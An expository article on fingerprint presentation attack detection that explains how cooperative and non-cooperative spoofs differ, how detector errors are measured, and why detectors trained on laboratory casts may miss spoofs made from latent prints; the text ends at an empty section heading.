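# Cooperative and Non-Cooperative Spoofs in Biometric Presentation Attack Detection

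## Presentation attacks, the detectors that look for them, and how errors are counted

Presentation attack detection is the automated task of telling a real finger, face, eye or voice from something presented to a biometric sensor in its place. Detectors mostly learn from spoofs, artificial copies that researchers make in a laboratory, usually with the knowing help of the person being copied. Spoofs made with this help are called cooperative or consensual. An attacker normally lacks it and has to work from a trace or recording that the person never provided for copying, which produces a non-cooperative spoof. The two kinds may look different to a sensor, so a detector that scores well on cooperative spoofs may not score well on non-cooperative ones. Measurements of this gap are easy to misread without some background on how the systems work and how their errors are counted.

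### Where the detector sits

A biometric system recognises people by their bodies or behaviour rather than by a password or card. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, divide the usual pipeline into a sensor, a feature extractor and a matcher. The sensor, such as a fingerprint reader or camera, turns the trait into a digital image. The feature extractor reduces that image to a compact description, which for a fingerprint often means the points where ridges end or split. The matcher compares this description with one stored when the person enrolled. In verification, such as unlocking a phone, the system checks the person against a single claimed identity. In identification, it searches a whole database.

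The comparison produces a score, and the system accepts the claim if the score passes a threshold, which the operator can set.

The presentation attack detector, or PAD, normally runs before the matcher. ISO/IEC 19795-1 (2021), a standard on biometric performance testing, describes a verification system that captures a sample, cleans it up, extracts features and checks quality. The system then runs the attack check, which can reject the sample before any comparison. The same check can run at enrolment. Products may merge or reorder these steps, and some combine the detector's and matcher's scores into one.

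A matcher cannot replace a detector, because a good copy of a person's finger has that person's ridges. A matcher that reports a match has compared the patterns correctly, even though the object on the glass is a copy.

### What counts as an attack

In the framework part of their 30107 series on presentation attack detection, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2023) define a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture device "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". A bona fide presentation is one without that goal. The attacker may be an impostor, who wants the system to recognize them as someone else, or a concealer, who wants to avoid recognition. Attackers who copy a particular person's trait are impostors.

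The series covers only what happens at the sensor. It excludes tampering with the hardware or with data travelling between components, as well as morphed photographs, which blend two faces into one enrolment picture.

Some of the vocabulary needs care:

- The standards' term for the thing presented is "presentation attack instrument". It covers artificial copies, which most researchers call spoofs, but also altered fingers and fingers from dead bodies.
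- Liveness detection, which looks for signs of life such as a pulse, is one branch of presentation attack detection. Many papers use the two names interchangeably.
- "Cooperative", in the vocabulary standard from ISO/IEC (2022), describes a person at the sensor who wants the capture to succeed. An impostor holding a spoof can be cooperative in that sense. In writing on spoofs, the word describes the person whose trait somebody copied.
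- A "species" of attack instrument, as ISO/IEC (2023) define it in the testing part of the 30107 series, is a class that shares one production method across different people's traits. Fake fingers of the same material, made the same way from twenty volunteers, form one species. It follows that a copy from a willing finger and a copy from a print left on a surface belong to different species even if the material is identical.

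Whether a presentation is an attack depends, by definition, on the person's purpose, but a detector has only the recorded data. It may therefore mistake a legitimate user for an attacker if the user's presentation looks odd enough.

### How a detector learns

*Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Fingerprint Biometrics* (Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues, 2023) divides detectors into hardware-based and software-based. Hardware-based detectors add a device to the sensor to measure a property of living tissue, such as sweat, blood pressure or odour. Software-based detectors work on the image that an ordinary sensor produces. Hardware-based detectors usually catch more fakes, but they cost more and intrude more on the user.

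Skin absorbs, reflects and scatters light in its own way, and manufacturers design sensors for skin, so a different material tends to leave small traces in the image. A real print and its copy can still look so alike that a person has trouble telling them apart after a short inspection.

Earlier software detectors look for these traces with hand-designed texture features. Banks of filters detect fine local patterns, and a classifier learns which patterns go with spoofs. Neural networks learn features directly from the pixels, often from small patches of the print, and have replaced hand-designed features in much of the field as larger image collections have become available.

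Training is similar in both cases. Developers gather images and label each one "bona fide" or "spoof". The program scores every image, and a training procedure compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the program's internal parameters to make wrong scores rarer. After many rounds, the result is a function that takes an image and returns a number, for instance from 0 (surely a spoof) to 100 (surely live). The system decides by comparing this number with a threshold. With a threshold of 50, it treats an image that scores 63 as live and one that scores 41 as an attack.

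The program learns whatever separates the training images of living fingers from those of spoofs, which might be a real property of skin or the air bubbles typical of one casting material. Either would give good scores on similar images, but only the skin property would help much with a different kind of spoof, and the training scores alone do not show which one the program has learned. Galbally and colleagues cite work in which the error rates of software detectors rose as much as threefold on materials absent from training.

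### The detector's two errors

A detector can let an attack through, or it can turn away a real user. The standard rates count these separately:

- **APCER**, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attack presentations that the detector classifies as bona fide.
- **BPCER**, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of bona fide presentations that it classifies as attacks.

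ISO/IEC define APCER separately for each attack species. Competition papers often also use the name APCER for a pooled figure over all the attack images in a test.

To see why the separation matters, suppose a test has 1,000 bona fide images and 100 spoof images, 50 of species A and 50 of species B. The detector resembles the one above, with scores from 0 to 100, and the testers try three thresholds.

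| Threshold | Bona fide rejected (BPCER) | A accepted (APCER) | B accepted (APCER) | Pooled APCER | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 46 of 50 (92%) | 58% | 94.5% |
| 50 | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 38 of 50 (76%) | 40% | 95.5% |
| 70 | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15% | 91.4% |

At a threshold of 50, the detector correctly classifies 990 of the 1,000 bona fide images and 60 of the 100 spoofs, for an accuracy of 95.5%. But it accepts the other 40 spoofs, and an attacker who uses species B succeeds about three times in four. The accuracy is high because ten in every eleven images are bona fide, and the detector classifies 99% of those correctly. If the testers had used 100 bona fide images and 1,000 spoofs, with the same mix of spoof species, the detector would have scored 63.5% at the same threshold.

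Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Raising it to 70 cuts the pooled APCER from 40% to 15%, but 80 in 1,000 real users have to try again, up from 10. Overall accuracy falls, although a bank might well prefer this setting. Lowering the threshold to 30 accepts nearly every real user but also more than half the spoofs. The right threshold depends on how much damage a break-in would do and how much annoyance users will tolerate. Because the two errors trade off, an APCER is hard to interpret without the BPCER at the same threshold.

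The pooled figure can also hide a species that a system never detects. ISO/IEC illustrate this with two systems facing ten species. System 1 detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, which gives 90% overall. System 2 detects 85% of attacks from each species. System 1 is worse for security, since an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get in every time. To give a single figure for attackers of a given capability, ISO/IEC therefore use the highest APCER of any species, not the average. In the invented test, that would be 76% at a threshold of 50.

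Small counts also add uncertainty. Species A had zero acceptances in 50 presentations at a threshold of 70, but the true rate could still be as high as nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. That estimate assumes the presentations are independent, and repeated presses of a few fakes are not.

Detector error rates measured in a laboratory are hard to apply to real use because testers have no representative population of attacks to sample. Testers of a matcher can recruit people who represent the intended users, and they expect the error rates to hold roughly steady if they add more. For detectors, ISO/IEC points out that any material able to present ridges to a sensor is a candidate for an attack, that tens of thousands of species can easily be defined from current materials alone, and that results on one set of instruments cannot be assumed to apply to another. The tester's skill also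 matters, and a different laboratory may get a higher or lower APCER for the same species. On this view, an APCER above zero proves that a species can succeed but is a poor predictor of how often it will.

### Errors of the matcher and of the whole system

The ISO/IEC vocabulary also defines error rates for the matcher. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of completed comparisons between different people that result in a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of completed comparisons between two captures of the same trait that result in a non-match. Testers used to call the different-person comparisons "impostor trials", but they do not model real impostors. They pair one person's sample with another person's record, so a very low FMR is no evidence of resistance to spoofs.

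Failure to extract (FTX) is a separate outcome, in which the software cannot derive features from a sample. The word "completed" in the two definitions above excludes these samples from both rates. A system that cannot extract features from difficult images can therefore look more accurate than it is unless its FTX is reported alongside those rates.

The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostor attacks of one species that the complete verification system accepts. Older papers use a related term, IAPMR. Where the detector and matcher work in sequence, a spoof has to get past both. If 40 of 100 spoofs pass the detector and 28 of those 40 also match the enrolled finger, the APCER is 40% and the IAPAR is 28%. A blurred or partial copy might pass the detector but fail to match, so APCER alone can overstate the danger from poor copies. This matters for non-cooperative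 spoofs, whose makers may have only a fragment of a print to work from.

### LivDet

Much of the public evidence on fingerprint spoofs comes from the Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition, or LivDet. According to *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022), the University of Cagliari and Clarkson University founded it in 2009 and have held it every two years since, without ever entering it. Biometric Update's *LivDet 2025*, which announced the ninth edition, lists Hochschule Darmstadt as a third organiser. Entrants in the algorithms branch submit a program that gives each fingerprint image a liveness score from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold, or a special value if it cannot process the image. Since 2019 they have also had to supply an integrated score that takes into account the match with an enrolled finger.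 Up to 2021 the organisers gave entrants a training set and withheld the test images. The early editions used much the same spoof materials in both sets, and the organisers came to suspect that entrants were tuning their programs to those materials. In 2015 they added some materials to the test set that were not in the training set, and from 2017 they used entirely different materials in the two sets. *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) lists two material labels for one scanner's training spoofs in 2021 and three different labels for its test spoofs. In 2025 the organisers supplied no training data, and entrants had to choose and declare their own.

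*LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of the trade-off in the invented table. One integrated system accepted only 0.22% of attacks, but its FNMR was 99.7%, so it also rejected almost all genuine users. Another entry had a BPCER of 1.0% and an APCER of 96.2%, so its detector stopped very few attacks. Its IAPAR was nevertheless 50.7%, presumably because comparison with the enrolled finger stopped many of the spoofs that the detector had missed. To make results like the first system's harder to miss, the 2023 edition of the ISO/IEC testing standard added RIAPAR, which is the IAPAR plus the rate at which the system rejects genuine users. Using the FNMR in place of that rejection rate gives a RIAPAR of about 100% for the first system and about 70% for the second, whose FNMR was 18.8%.

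The University of Cagliari says on the competition's website that everyone whose fingerprints went into the 2025 test data had given explicit consent. The researchers reproduced the prints solely for research.

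## What cooperation means when a biometric trait is copied

Impersonating someone with a spoof involves two people: the person whose trait is copied and the person who presents the spoof to the sensor. Writers on spoofs use "cooperative" to describe the first person, and the international standards use it to describe the second.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022) defines a cooperative person at the sensor as one "actively working in accordance with stated directions" so that the biometric operation succeeds. An uncooperative person knows about the capture and wants it to fail, and might deliberately press a finger down badly. An indifferent person does not care whether it succeeds. A presentation is "non-cognizant" if the person is unaware of it, as when a camera films passers-by. ISO/IEC use a separate term, "subversive", for dishonesty, so an impostor who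 follows the instructions is both cooperative and subversive. The 2022 edition is still current, and according to Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming*, the UK's principal expert on the standard expects the next one in 2027.

None of these terms describes the person whose finger the impostor copied. That person may be absent during the attack or unaware that a copy exists. But their cooperation in the copying largely determines what the maker has to work from, such as a whole finger held still or a smudged mark on a phone. It therefore affects the image that reaches the detector, and is the kind of cooperation that matters for spoofs.

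### The scale and its names

Spoofs fall on a rough scale according to how much the person copied has helped:

- For a cooperative spoof, the person knowingly helps, usually by letting the maker take an impression directly from the finger.
- For a semi-cooperative spoof, the person deliberately leaves a trace for a study, such as a print on a clean surface, and the maker works from the trace.
- For a non-cooperative spoof, the maker works from a trace or recording that the person did not provide for copying. An example is a latent print, the mark a finger leaves on a surface, from ordinary use of a phone.

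Authors divide this scale in different places. Johnson and Schuckers, in *Evaluation of Presentation Attack Detection* (2014), sort fingerprint attacks into cooperative, latent and synthetic. A cooperative spoof copies the trait directly, with the person's help; a latent spoof copies it indirectly, from a lifted print; and a synthetic print does not belong to any real person. The latent category covers both semi-cooperative and non-cooperative spoofs, because it does not specify whether the person meant to leave the print.

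*Skilled Impostor Attacks Against Fingerprint Verification Systems And Its Remedy* (Gottschlich, 2015) uses nearly the same three classes but defines the non-cooperative class by the person's role, as cases where the attacker gets the print "without agreement or help of that person". *A look at non-cooperative presentation attacks in fingerprint systems* (Marasco, Cando and colleagues, 2019) also contrasts cooperative with non-cooperative attacks, and gives replicas of finger marks taken without the person's knowledge as an example of the non-cooperative kind.

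The University of Cagliari researchers mostly classify spoofs by consent instead, as consensual, semi-consensual, or non-consensual (also "unconsensual"). They have not always applied these labels consistently. For two datasets in LivDet 2013, volunteers left prints on paper, from which the researchers made spoofs. Micheletto and colleagues call this method non-cooperative where they list the datasets and semi-consensual where they discuss that year's challenge. Casula, Orrù and colleagues (2020) call the same data unconsensual in *Are spoofs from latent fingerprints a real threat for the best state-of-art*. In a follow-up, *Towards realistic fingerprint presentation attacks* (2022), Casula, Micheletto and colleagues call the data semi-consensual because laboratory staff supervised the volunteers and the whole prints were clearly visible.

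The name ScreenSpoof, for spoofs made from photographs of prints on phone screens, has a similar problem. *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (2021) describes prints left during regular phone use but labels the method semi-consensual. In the original 2020 collection, volunteers placed their fingers on a cleaned screen when asked. The 2022 follow-up calls the data from those requested prints "in vitro" and the data from phones in daily use "in the wild". Only the "in the wild" spoofs are non-cooperative, so a result on "ScreenSpoof data" is hard to interpret without knowing which collection the testers used.

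### Hard cases

The scale combines whether the person knows about the copying, whether they agree to it, and whether the maker has access to the living trait or only to a trace of it. A paid volunteer in a laboratory knows about the copying, agrees to it, and provides the living trait, but in other situations one of these may hold without the others.

| Case | Does the person know? | Do they agree freely? | What the maker works from | Class |
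|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coerced person | Yes | No | The finger itself | Cooperative, but not consensual |
| A deceived person | No | No | The finger itself | Non-cooperative |
| A colleague who lends a print | Yes | Yes | The finger itself | Cooperative |
| A volunteer who lends a phone | Yes | Yes | Marks from ordinary use | Non-cooperative |
| A customer whose stored fingerprint record somebody steals | No | No | An image rebuilt from the record | Non-cooperative |
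| A synthetic print | Nobody to ask | Nobody to ask | A computer-generated image | Outside the scale |

Spoofs obtained by coercion or deception are hard to classify with the usual terms. In their 2022 paper, Casula and colleagues note that an attacker could use the consensual method through coercion, or by tricking the victim into pressing a finger onto something soft. Neither case is actually consensual. The spoof counts as cooperative if the person was coerced, because they still knew what their help was for, but as non-cooperative if they were tricked, because they did not knowingly help. Both spoofs come from direct contact with a finger, however, and a detector may respond to them much as it does to spoofs made with volunteers. A tester who records only the person's willingness would miss this similarity, which is a good reason to record the source of the copy separately.

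The reverse case is the "in the wild" collection, for which the Cagliari researchers asked volunteers only for consent to borrow their phones and develop the marks on them. The research was fully consensual, but the volunteers had not left those marks for copying, so the spoofs are non-cooperative for the purposes of detection.

A synthetic print has no owner who could help or refuse. Gottschlich worries that an attacker might enrol one as a new, virtual identity, which several people could then share. The print generators of the time tended to arrange ridge endings and splits unrealistically, and Gottschlich points to a statistical test that can separate such prints from real ones. Because the attack happens at enrolment, a detector that runs only when people log in would run too late to stop it.

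### Two events from 2013

In March 2013, police in Ferraz de Vasconcelos, near São Paulo, arrested a doctor who had been using silicone fingers to sign in absent colleagues at a hospital's attendance clock. According to *Fake fingers used for Brazil fraud*, a BBC story carried by MyJoyOnline, police said she had six of the fingers with her, and she was accused of covering for six colleagues. Associated Press' *Silicone fingers fool punch-in clock in Brazil* (2013), citing the newspaper O Globo, reports that she confessed to using the prints of 11 doctors and 20 nurses, who appeared to work five overnight shifts a month but worked only one. Bangkok Post's *Fake fingers to fool the boss at Brazil hospital* reports that five doctors were suspended. Gottschlich mentions later investigations that found as many as 300 of the town's civil servants were drawing pay without going to work, though not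 necessarily by using silicone copies.

Gottschlich classes the fraud as cooperative, and the colleagues had a reason to help, since they got credit for shifts they had skipped. According to Biometric Update's *Doctor caught red-fingered, buddy-punching absent co-workers in Brazilian hospital*, the doctor told police that her employer had forced her to take part under threat of losing her job. Her claim is about her own participation and is little evidence of whether the colleagues whose fingers she carried were willing. The same article reports that cameras installed near the clock after suspicions arose caught her in the act.

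Researchers often treat cooperative attacks as improbable. Marasco and colleagues think people are unlikely to agree to have their prints duplicated. Casula and colleagues write in their 2020 paper that such an attack could succeed only in the "hypothetical" case of an accomplice, or of a victim who does not notice the theft. This seems right for a phone or a bank account, where the person copied stands to lose. With an attendance clock, however, the enrolled person gains from the copy, so one would expect a willing accomplice.

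The best-known non-cooperative case came six months later, in September 2013. The Chaos Computer Club (2013), a German hackers' association, announced that it had unlocked an iPhone 5s with a fake finger copied from a print that the phone's user had left on glass. Apple had presented the phone less than two weeks earlier. DW's *Security issue for iPhone?* (2013) reported the result as a claim awaiting verification, and Gottschlich later used it as an example of a non-cooperative attack. If the user left the print on purpose for the demonstration, the attack was strictly semi-cooperative, but it was meant to represent one in which the phone's owner is a victim.

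These two events do not show which kind of attack is more common. The Brazilian case was a real fraud, apparently repeated over many shifts, while the German one was a public demonstration meant to prove a point. In 2020, Casula and colleagues argued that attacks using prints left on phone screens deserve more attention than their quality alone would suggest. They reasoned that cooperative spoofs are dangerous but rarely available to an attacker, whereas most people leave prints on their phones every day. The argument is plausible, but it is based on how easy the attacks are, not on how often they happen.

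### Why most datasets contain cooperative spoofs

Between 2009 and 2021, the LivDet organisers built 25 datasets for the algorithms part of the competition. According to Micheletto and colleagues, 21 contain spoofs made with direct help from the person copied. The other four, two from 2013 and two from 2021, contain spoofs made from latent prints, and the organisers describe them as semi-consensual or "pseudo-consensual". None of the 25 contains fully non-cooperative spoofs. According to *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*, the 2021 training data contained only consensual spoofs.

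One reason to use cooperative spoofs is quality, since a direct impression gives what Ghiani, Yambay and colleagues (2016), in an earlier review of the LivDet series, call "an almost perfect copy of a live finger". The laboratory can also put every volunteer through the same procedure, so the prints vary less in clarity and it is easier to compare materials or detectors. Casula and colleagues (2020) make a security argument based on "conservative design", the principle that designers should prepare for the most capable adversary they can anticipate. On this view cooperative spoofs are the "worst case", and a detector that stops them has passed the hardest test, although that depends on whether the best copies are also the hardest to detect.

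Testers also need to know whose finger they are copying. When LivDet tests a complete system, a live person enrols and the organisers present a spoof of the same finger. They need this pairing to count the spoofs that both pass the detector and match the enrolled record. Johnson and Schuckers, for example, use a dataset of 50 people, with two fingers each, and compare every spoof image with live images of the finger it copies. With no detector in place, their matcher accepted 98.35% of these comparisons in the test set. Testers could not calculate this rate for spoofs of unknown origin. A mark on a borrowed phone is harder to label, since it could come from any finger, or from somebody other than the phone's owner.

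The most practical obstacle is probably collecting enough usable prints. In the "in the wild" collection, about half of the photographs were useless because the prints overlapped or were distorted, which left 67 usable prints, 11 of them partial. The earlier supervised collection had 300 prints, from all ten fingers of 30 people. Both collections contain roughly 2,000 spoof images per sensor, but to reach that number the researchers captured each spoof ten times in the wild collection, compared with twice in the supervised one. Repeated captures show how well a detector handles changes in pressure and position, but they add much less information about how well it handles different people's prints.

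Ghiani and colleagues point out that an attacker could find it hard to persuade someone to give a cast of their finger, and that obtaining one of their latent prints is potentially much easier. For a laboratory, taking a cast is easier because the volunteer is already in the room. An attacker also needs only one print that works, while a dataset needs hundreds, from many people.

The last reason is consent. Secretly copying strangers' fingerprints would reproduce a non-cooperative attack most faithfully, but researchers can't reasonably do it. Even for the latent prints of 2013, Ghiani and colleagues state that every subject knew about the copying and fully agreed to it. For the 2025 competition, the University of Cagliari cites European data protection law, lets participants withdraw and have their data deleted, and does not share the data. Such rules also limit what a public benchmark can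 contain. Researchers can still make non-cooperative spoofs, as the borrowed phones show, but the rules make such a study more complicated than asking a volunteer to provide a fingerprint.

### The assumption that cooperative training is enough

Developers train detectors mostly on cooperative spoofs but use them against attackers who may have had no cooperation from the person whose trait they copied. Marasco and colleagues point out that this assumes a detector trained on cooperative spoofs will also catch non-cooperative ones. They trace the assumption to a belief that latent prints are of low quality, so copies made from them are unlikely to get an attacker in, even without a dedicated detector. In their experiments, existing detectors performed worse on non-cooperative attacks. Casula and colleagues described the same reasoning in 2022 and added that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet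 confirmed it.

A latent print loses many of the finger's details, and Ghiani and colleagues note that the image processing used in 2013 removed still more, so the resulting spoof looked much less like the original. That does not necessarily make the spoof easier for a detector to recognise. Casula and colleagues cite earlier work that found no significant correlation between an image's quality score and its liveness score. A detector that has learned to look for a flaw typical of spoofs cast from a direct impression could accept a cruder spoof made another way if it lacks that flaw.

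The assumption also confuses two ways of stopping an attack. A partial copy that fails to match the enrolled finger is rejected even if the detector doesn't recognise it as a spoof. But someone who enrols a fake finger under a new name, as in the synthetic case, does not have to match an existing record, so the matcher would not stop a poor fake that the detector missed.

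## How the way a spoof is made changes what a detector sees

An image-based detector receives only a sensor's image of a spoof, which it reduces to a score. The spoof's maker worked either from the finger itself or from a trace of it. Each step from finger to score can lose information and add features that were never on the finger. Cooperative and non-cooperative spoofs differ most at the first step, when the maker copies the finger, and that difference carries through the later steps.

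### From finger to score

| Step | What can be lost | What can be added |
|---|---|---|
| Finger to trace | Parts of the print, fine ridge detail | Dirt, background, overlapping marks |
| Trace to spoof | Detail too fine for the processing or the material to keep | Processing artefacts, texture and flaws of the material |
| Spoof to sensor image | Detail too fine for the sensor | Sensor noise, effects of pressure and placement |
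| Image to score | Everything except one number | Nothing |

The first step is short for a cooperative spoof because the maker takes an impression directly from the finger. With a latent print, this step causes most of the loss in quality. In 2020, Casula and colleagues listed the usual defects: a noisy or complex background, missing parts of the ridge pattern, and ridges that are hard to make out. Ordinary tapping and scrolling on a phone almost always leave partial, overlapping marks.

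Later steps cannot recover detail that the trace lacks. Software can sharpen a blurred ridge, but it has to estimate where the ridge ran, and a wrong estimate adds something to the copy that the finger never had. The sensor also affects which details appear in the image. In the 2022 follow-up, Casula and colleagues saw the background noise of spoofs made from marks left on phones in everyday use more clearly in one sensor's images than in another's.

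The matcher needs the ridge pattern, so a missing piece of the print usually makes a match less likely. The detector judges where the image came from, so either a missing piece or a patch of residue could reveal the spoof if the detector has learned to treat it as a sign of one. The detector's score doesn't show which of these happened. Two spoof images with almost nothing in common can both score 63, one because it copies skin very well and the other because its flaws are unfamiliar to the detector.

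### Attacks as a mixture

It is more useful to think of spoofs as a mixture of many components than as the single class used in training. Each component is a combination of fabrication method, material, maker and sensor. A component is narrower than an ISO/IEC "species", which fixes the production method but not who made the spoof or which sensor recorded it. Two methods, five materials, three makers and two sensors give 60 components, and a laboratory that tests all five materials with one method, one maker and one sensor covers five of them.

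The detector has a separate APCER for each component at a given threshold. Its APCER in use is the sum of these, each multiplied by the component's share of the attacks:

deployed APCER = (share 1 × APCER 1) + (share 2 × APCER 2) + …

Suppose a detector accepts 5% of cooperative spoofs and 50% of non-cooperative ones. A test with only cooperative spoofs gives an APCER of 5%. If 80% of the attacks in deployment are non-cooperative, the same detector at the same threshold accepts 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50% = 41% of all attacks. The table also shows what would happen if the detector accepted only 1% of non-cooperative spoofs.

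| Non-cooperative share of attacks | Deployed APCER if the detector accepts 50% of them | Deployed APCER if it accepts 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 3% |
| 80% | 41% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 1% |

So a cooperative test can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the model alone does not determine which.

Casula and colleagues considered the cooperative attack dangerous but rare. In the mixture, it has a high APCER but makes up a tiny share of attacks, so it adds little to the overall APCER in deployment. An easier attack with a moderate APCER could account for most of that figure.

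The shares are the weak point of the model because nobody has measured them and attackers choose them. If attackers discover that one component works, its share will grow. This is a good reason to report the ISO/IEC metric, the highest APCER of any species, alongside an average. In the example, this maximum is 50% whatever the shares are, but a test without non-cooperative spoofs would measure it as 5%.

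The factors can interact. A material that is easy to detect with one fabrication method may be hard to detect with another, so a laboratory can't measure each factor's effect separately and add up the results. Unlike a new fabrication method, material or maker, a new sensor also changes the bona fide images, so it can raise the BPCER as well as the APCER.

### Changed shares and missing components

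The mixture can differ between test and deployment in two ways. In the milder one, the test contains every component but in the wrong proportions. An operator who has both APCERs from the example and learns that 30% of attacks in deployment are non-cooperative can calculate the APCER in deployment as 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%. This calculation, which statisticians call reweighting, requires no new data.

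Reweighting fails if a component is missing from the test, because there is no measured error rate to reweight. If 80% of attacks in deployment are non-cooperative and the test contained none, the operator knows only the cooperative part of the sum, 0.2 × 5% = 1%. The non-cooperative part could be anything from zero to 80%, so the deployed APCER lies between 1% and 81%. If only 10% of attacks came from the missing component, the range would be 4.5% to 14.5%. A missing component therefore has a limited effect on the average while its share of attacks is small, but the effect could grow if attackers start to favour it.

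A detector may do badly on a type of spoof that is missing only from its training data, but the test will reveal this. If the test data lacks that type, the detector's error on it stays unknown, even if the detector handles it well. Most cooperative collections leave non-cooperative spoofs out of both the training and test data.

Collecting more types of spoof reduces the problem of unseen attacks but doesn't eliminate it. *Learning One Class Representations for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) argues that developers cannot anticipate every attack, and that even a face video replayed on a different device could count as unseen. *Autoencoders for Open-Set Presentation Attack Detection* (Bastos, George and colleagues, 2026) still found that most methods for faces handle only the attack types they were trained on. Jain and colleagues complained in 2021 that many papers on spoof detection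 kept working on known materials, where accuracy was already nearly perfect, and ignored the harder problem of unknown ones.

### The worst-case argument

The unknown part of the sum would matter much less if the missing spoofs were reliably easier to detect. This is what people assume when they call cooperative spoofs the "worst case". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Cooperative spoofs resemble real fingers more closely than non-cooperative spoofs do.
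2. The more closely a spoof resembles a real finger, the harder it is to detect.
3. Therefore, a detector's APCER on cooperative spoofs is an upper limit on its APCER on non-cooperative ones.

If this were right, the operator with the range of 1% to 81% could narrow it to between 1% and 5%.

The first premise seems mostly true of the ridge pattern, since a direct impression avoids the losses of the first step. It is less clearly true of other properties, such as image brightness or texture, where a rougher copy might be closer to skin.

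The second premise is weaker because most detectors learn from two classes. Training gives them a boundary between the bona fide images and the spoofs in the collection, but that boundary need not surround live skin. The premise would hold for a detector that measured how far an image is from live skin and rejected everything beyond a certain distance.

A simplified detector with two features shows how this can go wrong. Say that each image has a value from 0 to 10 for ridge detail and another for casting texture, meaning marks typical of a direct cast. The numbers are invented:

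| Type of image | Ridge detail | Casting texture | Distance from live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live finger | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperative spoof | 8 | 6 | 5.1 |
| Non-cooperative spoof | 3 | 2 | 6.1 |

The detector trains on the first two rows. Live fingers and cooperative spoofs have almost the same ridge detail, so the detector learns to rely mainly on casting texture. A straight boundary midway between the two groups puts the non-cooperative spoof on the live side, so the detector accepts it, even though it is a worse copy and lies further from a live finger than the cooperative spoof. In this example, a detector that used only distance from live fingers would reject the non-cooperative spoof at any threshold strict enough to reject the cooperative one.

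*Anomaly Detection-Based Unknown Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) reports an earlier argument that two-class face spoof detectors can also be biased towards the attacks they trained on. The alternative is to train on bona fide images alone, but *Learning One Class Representations* notes that such detectors do worse on known attacks because they don't learn from them. These detectors also measure distance between chosen or learned features, which may leave out whatever distinguishes a new spoof.

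If the worst-case argument holds, no detector should accept more of the non-cooperative spoofs than of the cooperative ones when the material, sensor and threshold are held fixed. A single clear exception would disprove the argument as an upper limit, although it might survive as a rule of thumb. The closest evidence is from 2022, when Casula and colleagues compared spoofs made from everyday marks on phones with cleaner ones made from prints that volunteers had left on request. The detectors rejected most of the rougher spoofs, but on one sensor two neural networks accepted more of the rough ones than of the clean ones. That counts against the second premise, though the cleaner spoofs were semi-cooperative rather than cooperative. The lack of correlation between image quality and liveness scores is less direct evidence against it, because a fingerprint quality score mainly measures how usable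 the ridges are for matching rather than how closely the spoof resembles skin.

There is still a decent case for the worst-case view. Many lossy spoofs are probably easy to catch, because blur and gaps are visible flaws. In LivDet 2013, the three winning algorithms were much more accurate on the latent-print datasets than on the consensual ones. A spoof that passes the detector may also fail to match the enrolled finger. Suppose 95% of the cooperative spoofs that pass also match, compared with 10% of the non-cooperative ones. With the APCERs of 5% and 50% given earlier, the whole system accepts 4.75% of cooperative attacks and 5% of non-cooperative attacks, so the tenfold gap almost disappears. But if 60% of the non-cooperative spoofs that pass also matched, the system would accept 30% of non-cooperative attacks, so this defence of the worst-case view needs measured match rates.

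### Shortcut learning

Machine-learning researchers would call the casting texture in the invented example a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those in the real world.

Researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned to classify the pictures by the shapes' positions and ignored what the shapes looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures,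 since the moons were smaller. Testing a network on pictures of the same kind cannot show which of these rules it uses.

In a medical example closer to spoof detection, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. A detector might learn similar shortcuts from a fingerprint collection if one laboratory made all the spoofs by one method, or captured them in different sessions from the live fingers. Geirhos and colleagues note that enlarging a dataset does not remove shortcuts, because large datasets have systematic biases too. More casts from the same laboratory would presumably contain the same clues.

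The way a spoof is made affects how much a test with unfamiliar materials can show. LivDet switched to using different materials for training and testing, which should expose a detector that relies on the texture of one material. But if the spoofs in both sets are made from direct impressions of the finger, any flaw typical of direct impressions will appear in both. A detector could rely on that flaw, do well on every new material, and then fail on a spoof made from a latent print.

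Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this point about machine learning in general, and it also applies to spoofs. The texture of a casting material is a good clue for detecting spoofs made of that material. It becomes a problem only when people take success with it as evidence that the detector will catch other spoofs.

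A detector can also learn a misleading sign of life. Casula and colleagues suggest this may explain the exceptions in their 2022 results, because the neural networks may have mistaken dirt from the phone screen for features of live skin, such as gland secretions. If so, the dirt in the non-cooperative trace made the spoof look more alive. To test this, they altered the brightness of some pixels and checked how the errors changed. *Navigating Shortcuts* describes this approach, detection by perturbation, as one of four families of methods. The results support the idea that the networks were sensitive to these pixels, but not that they had specifically learned to associate them with glands.

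### Thresholds that do not transfer

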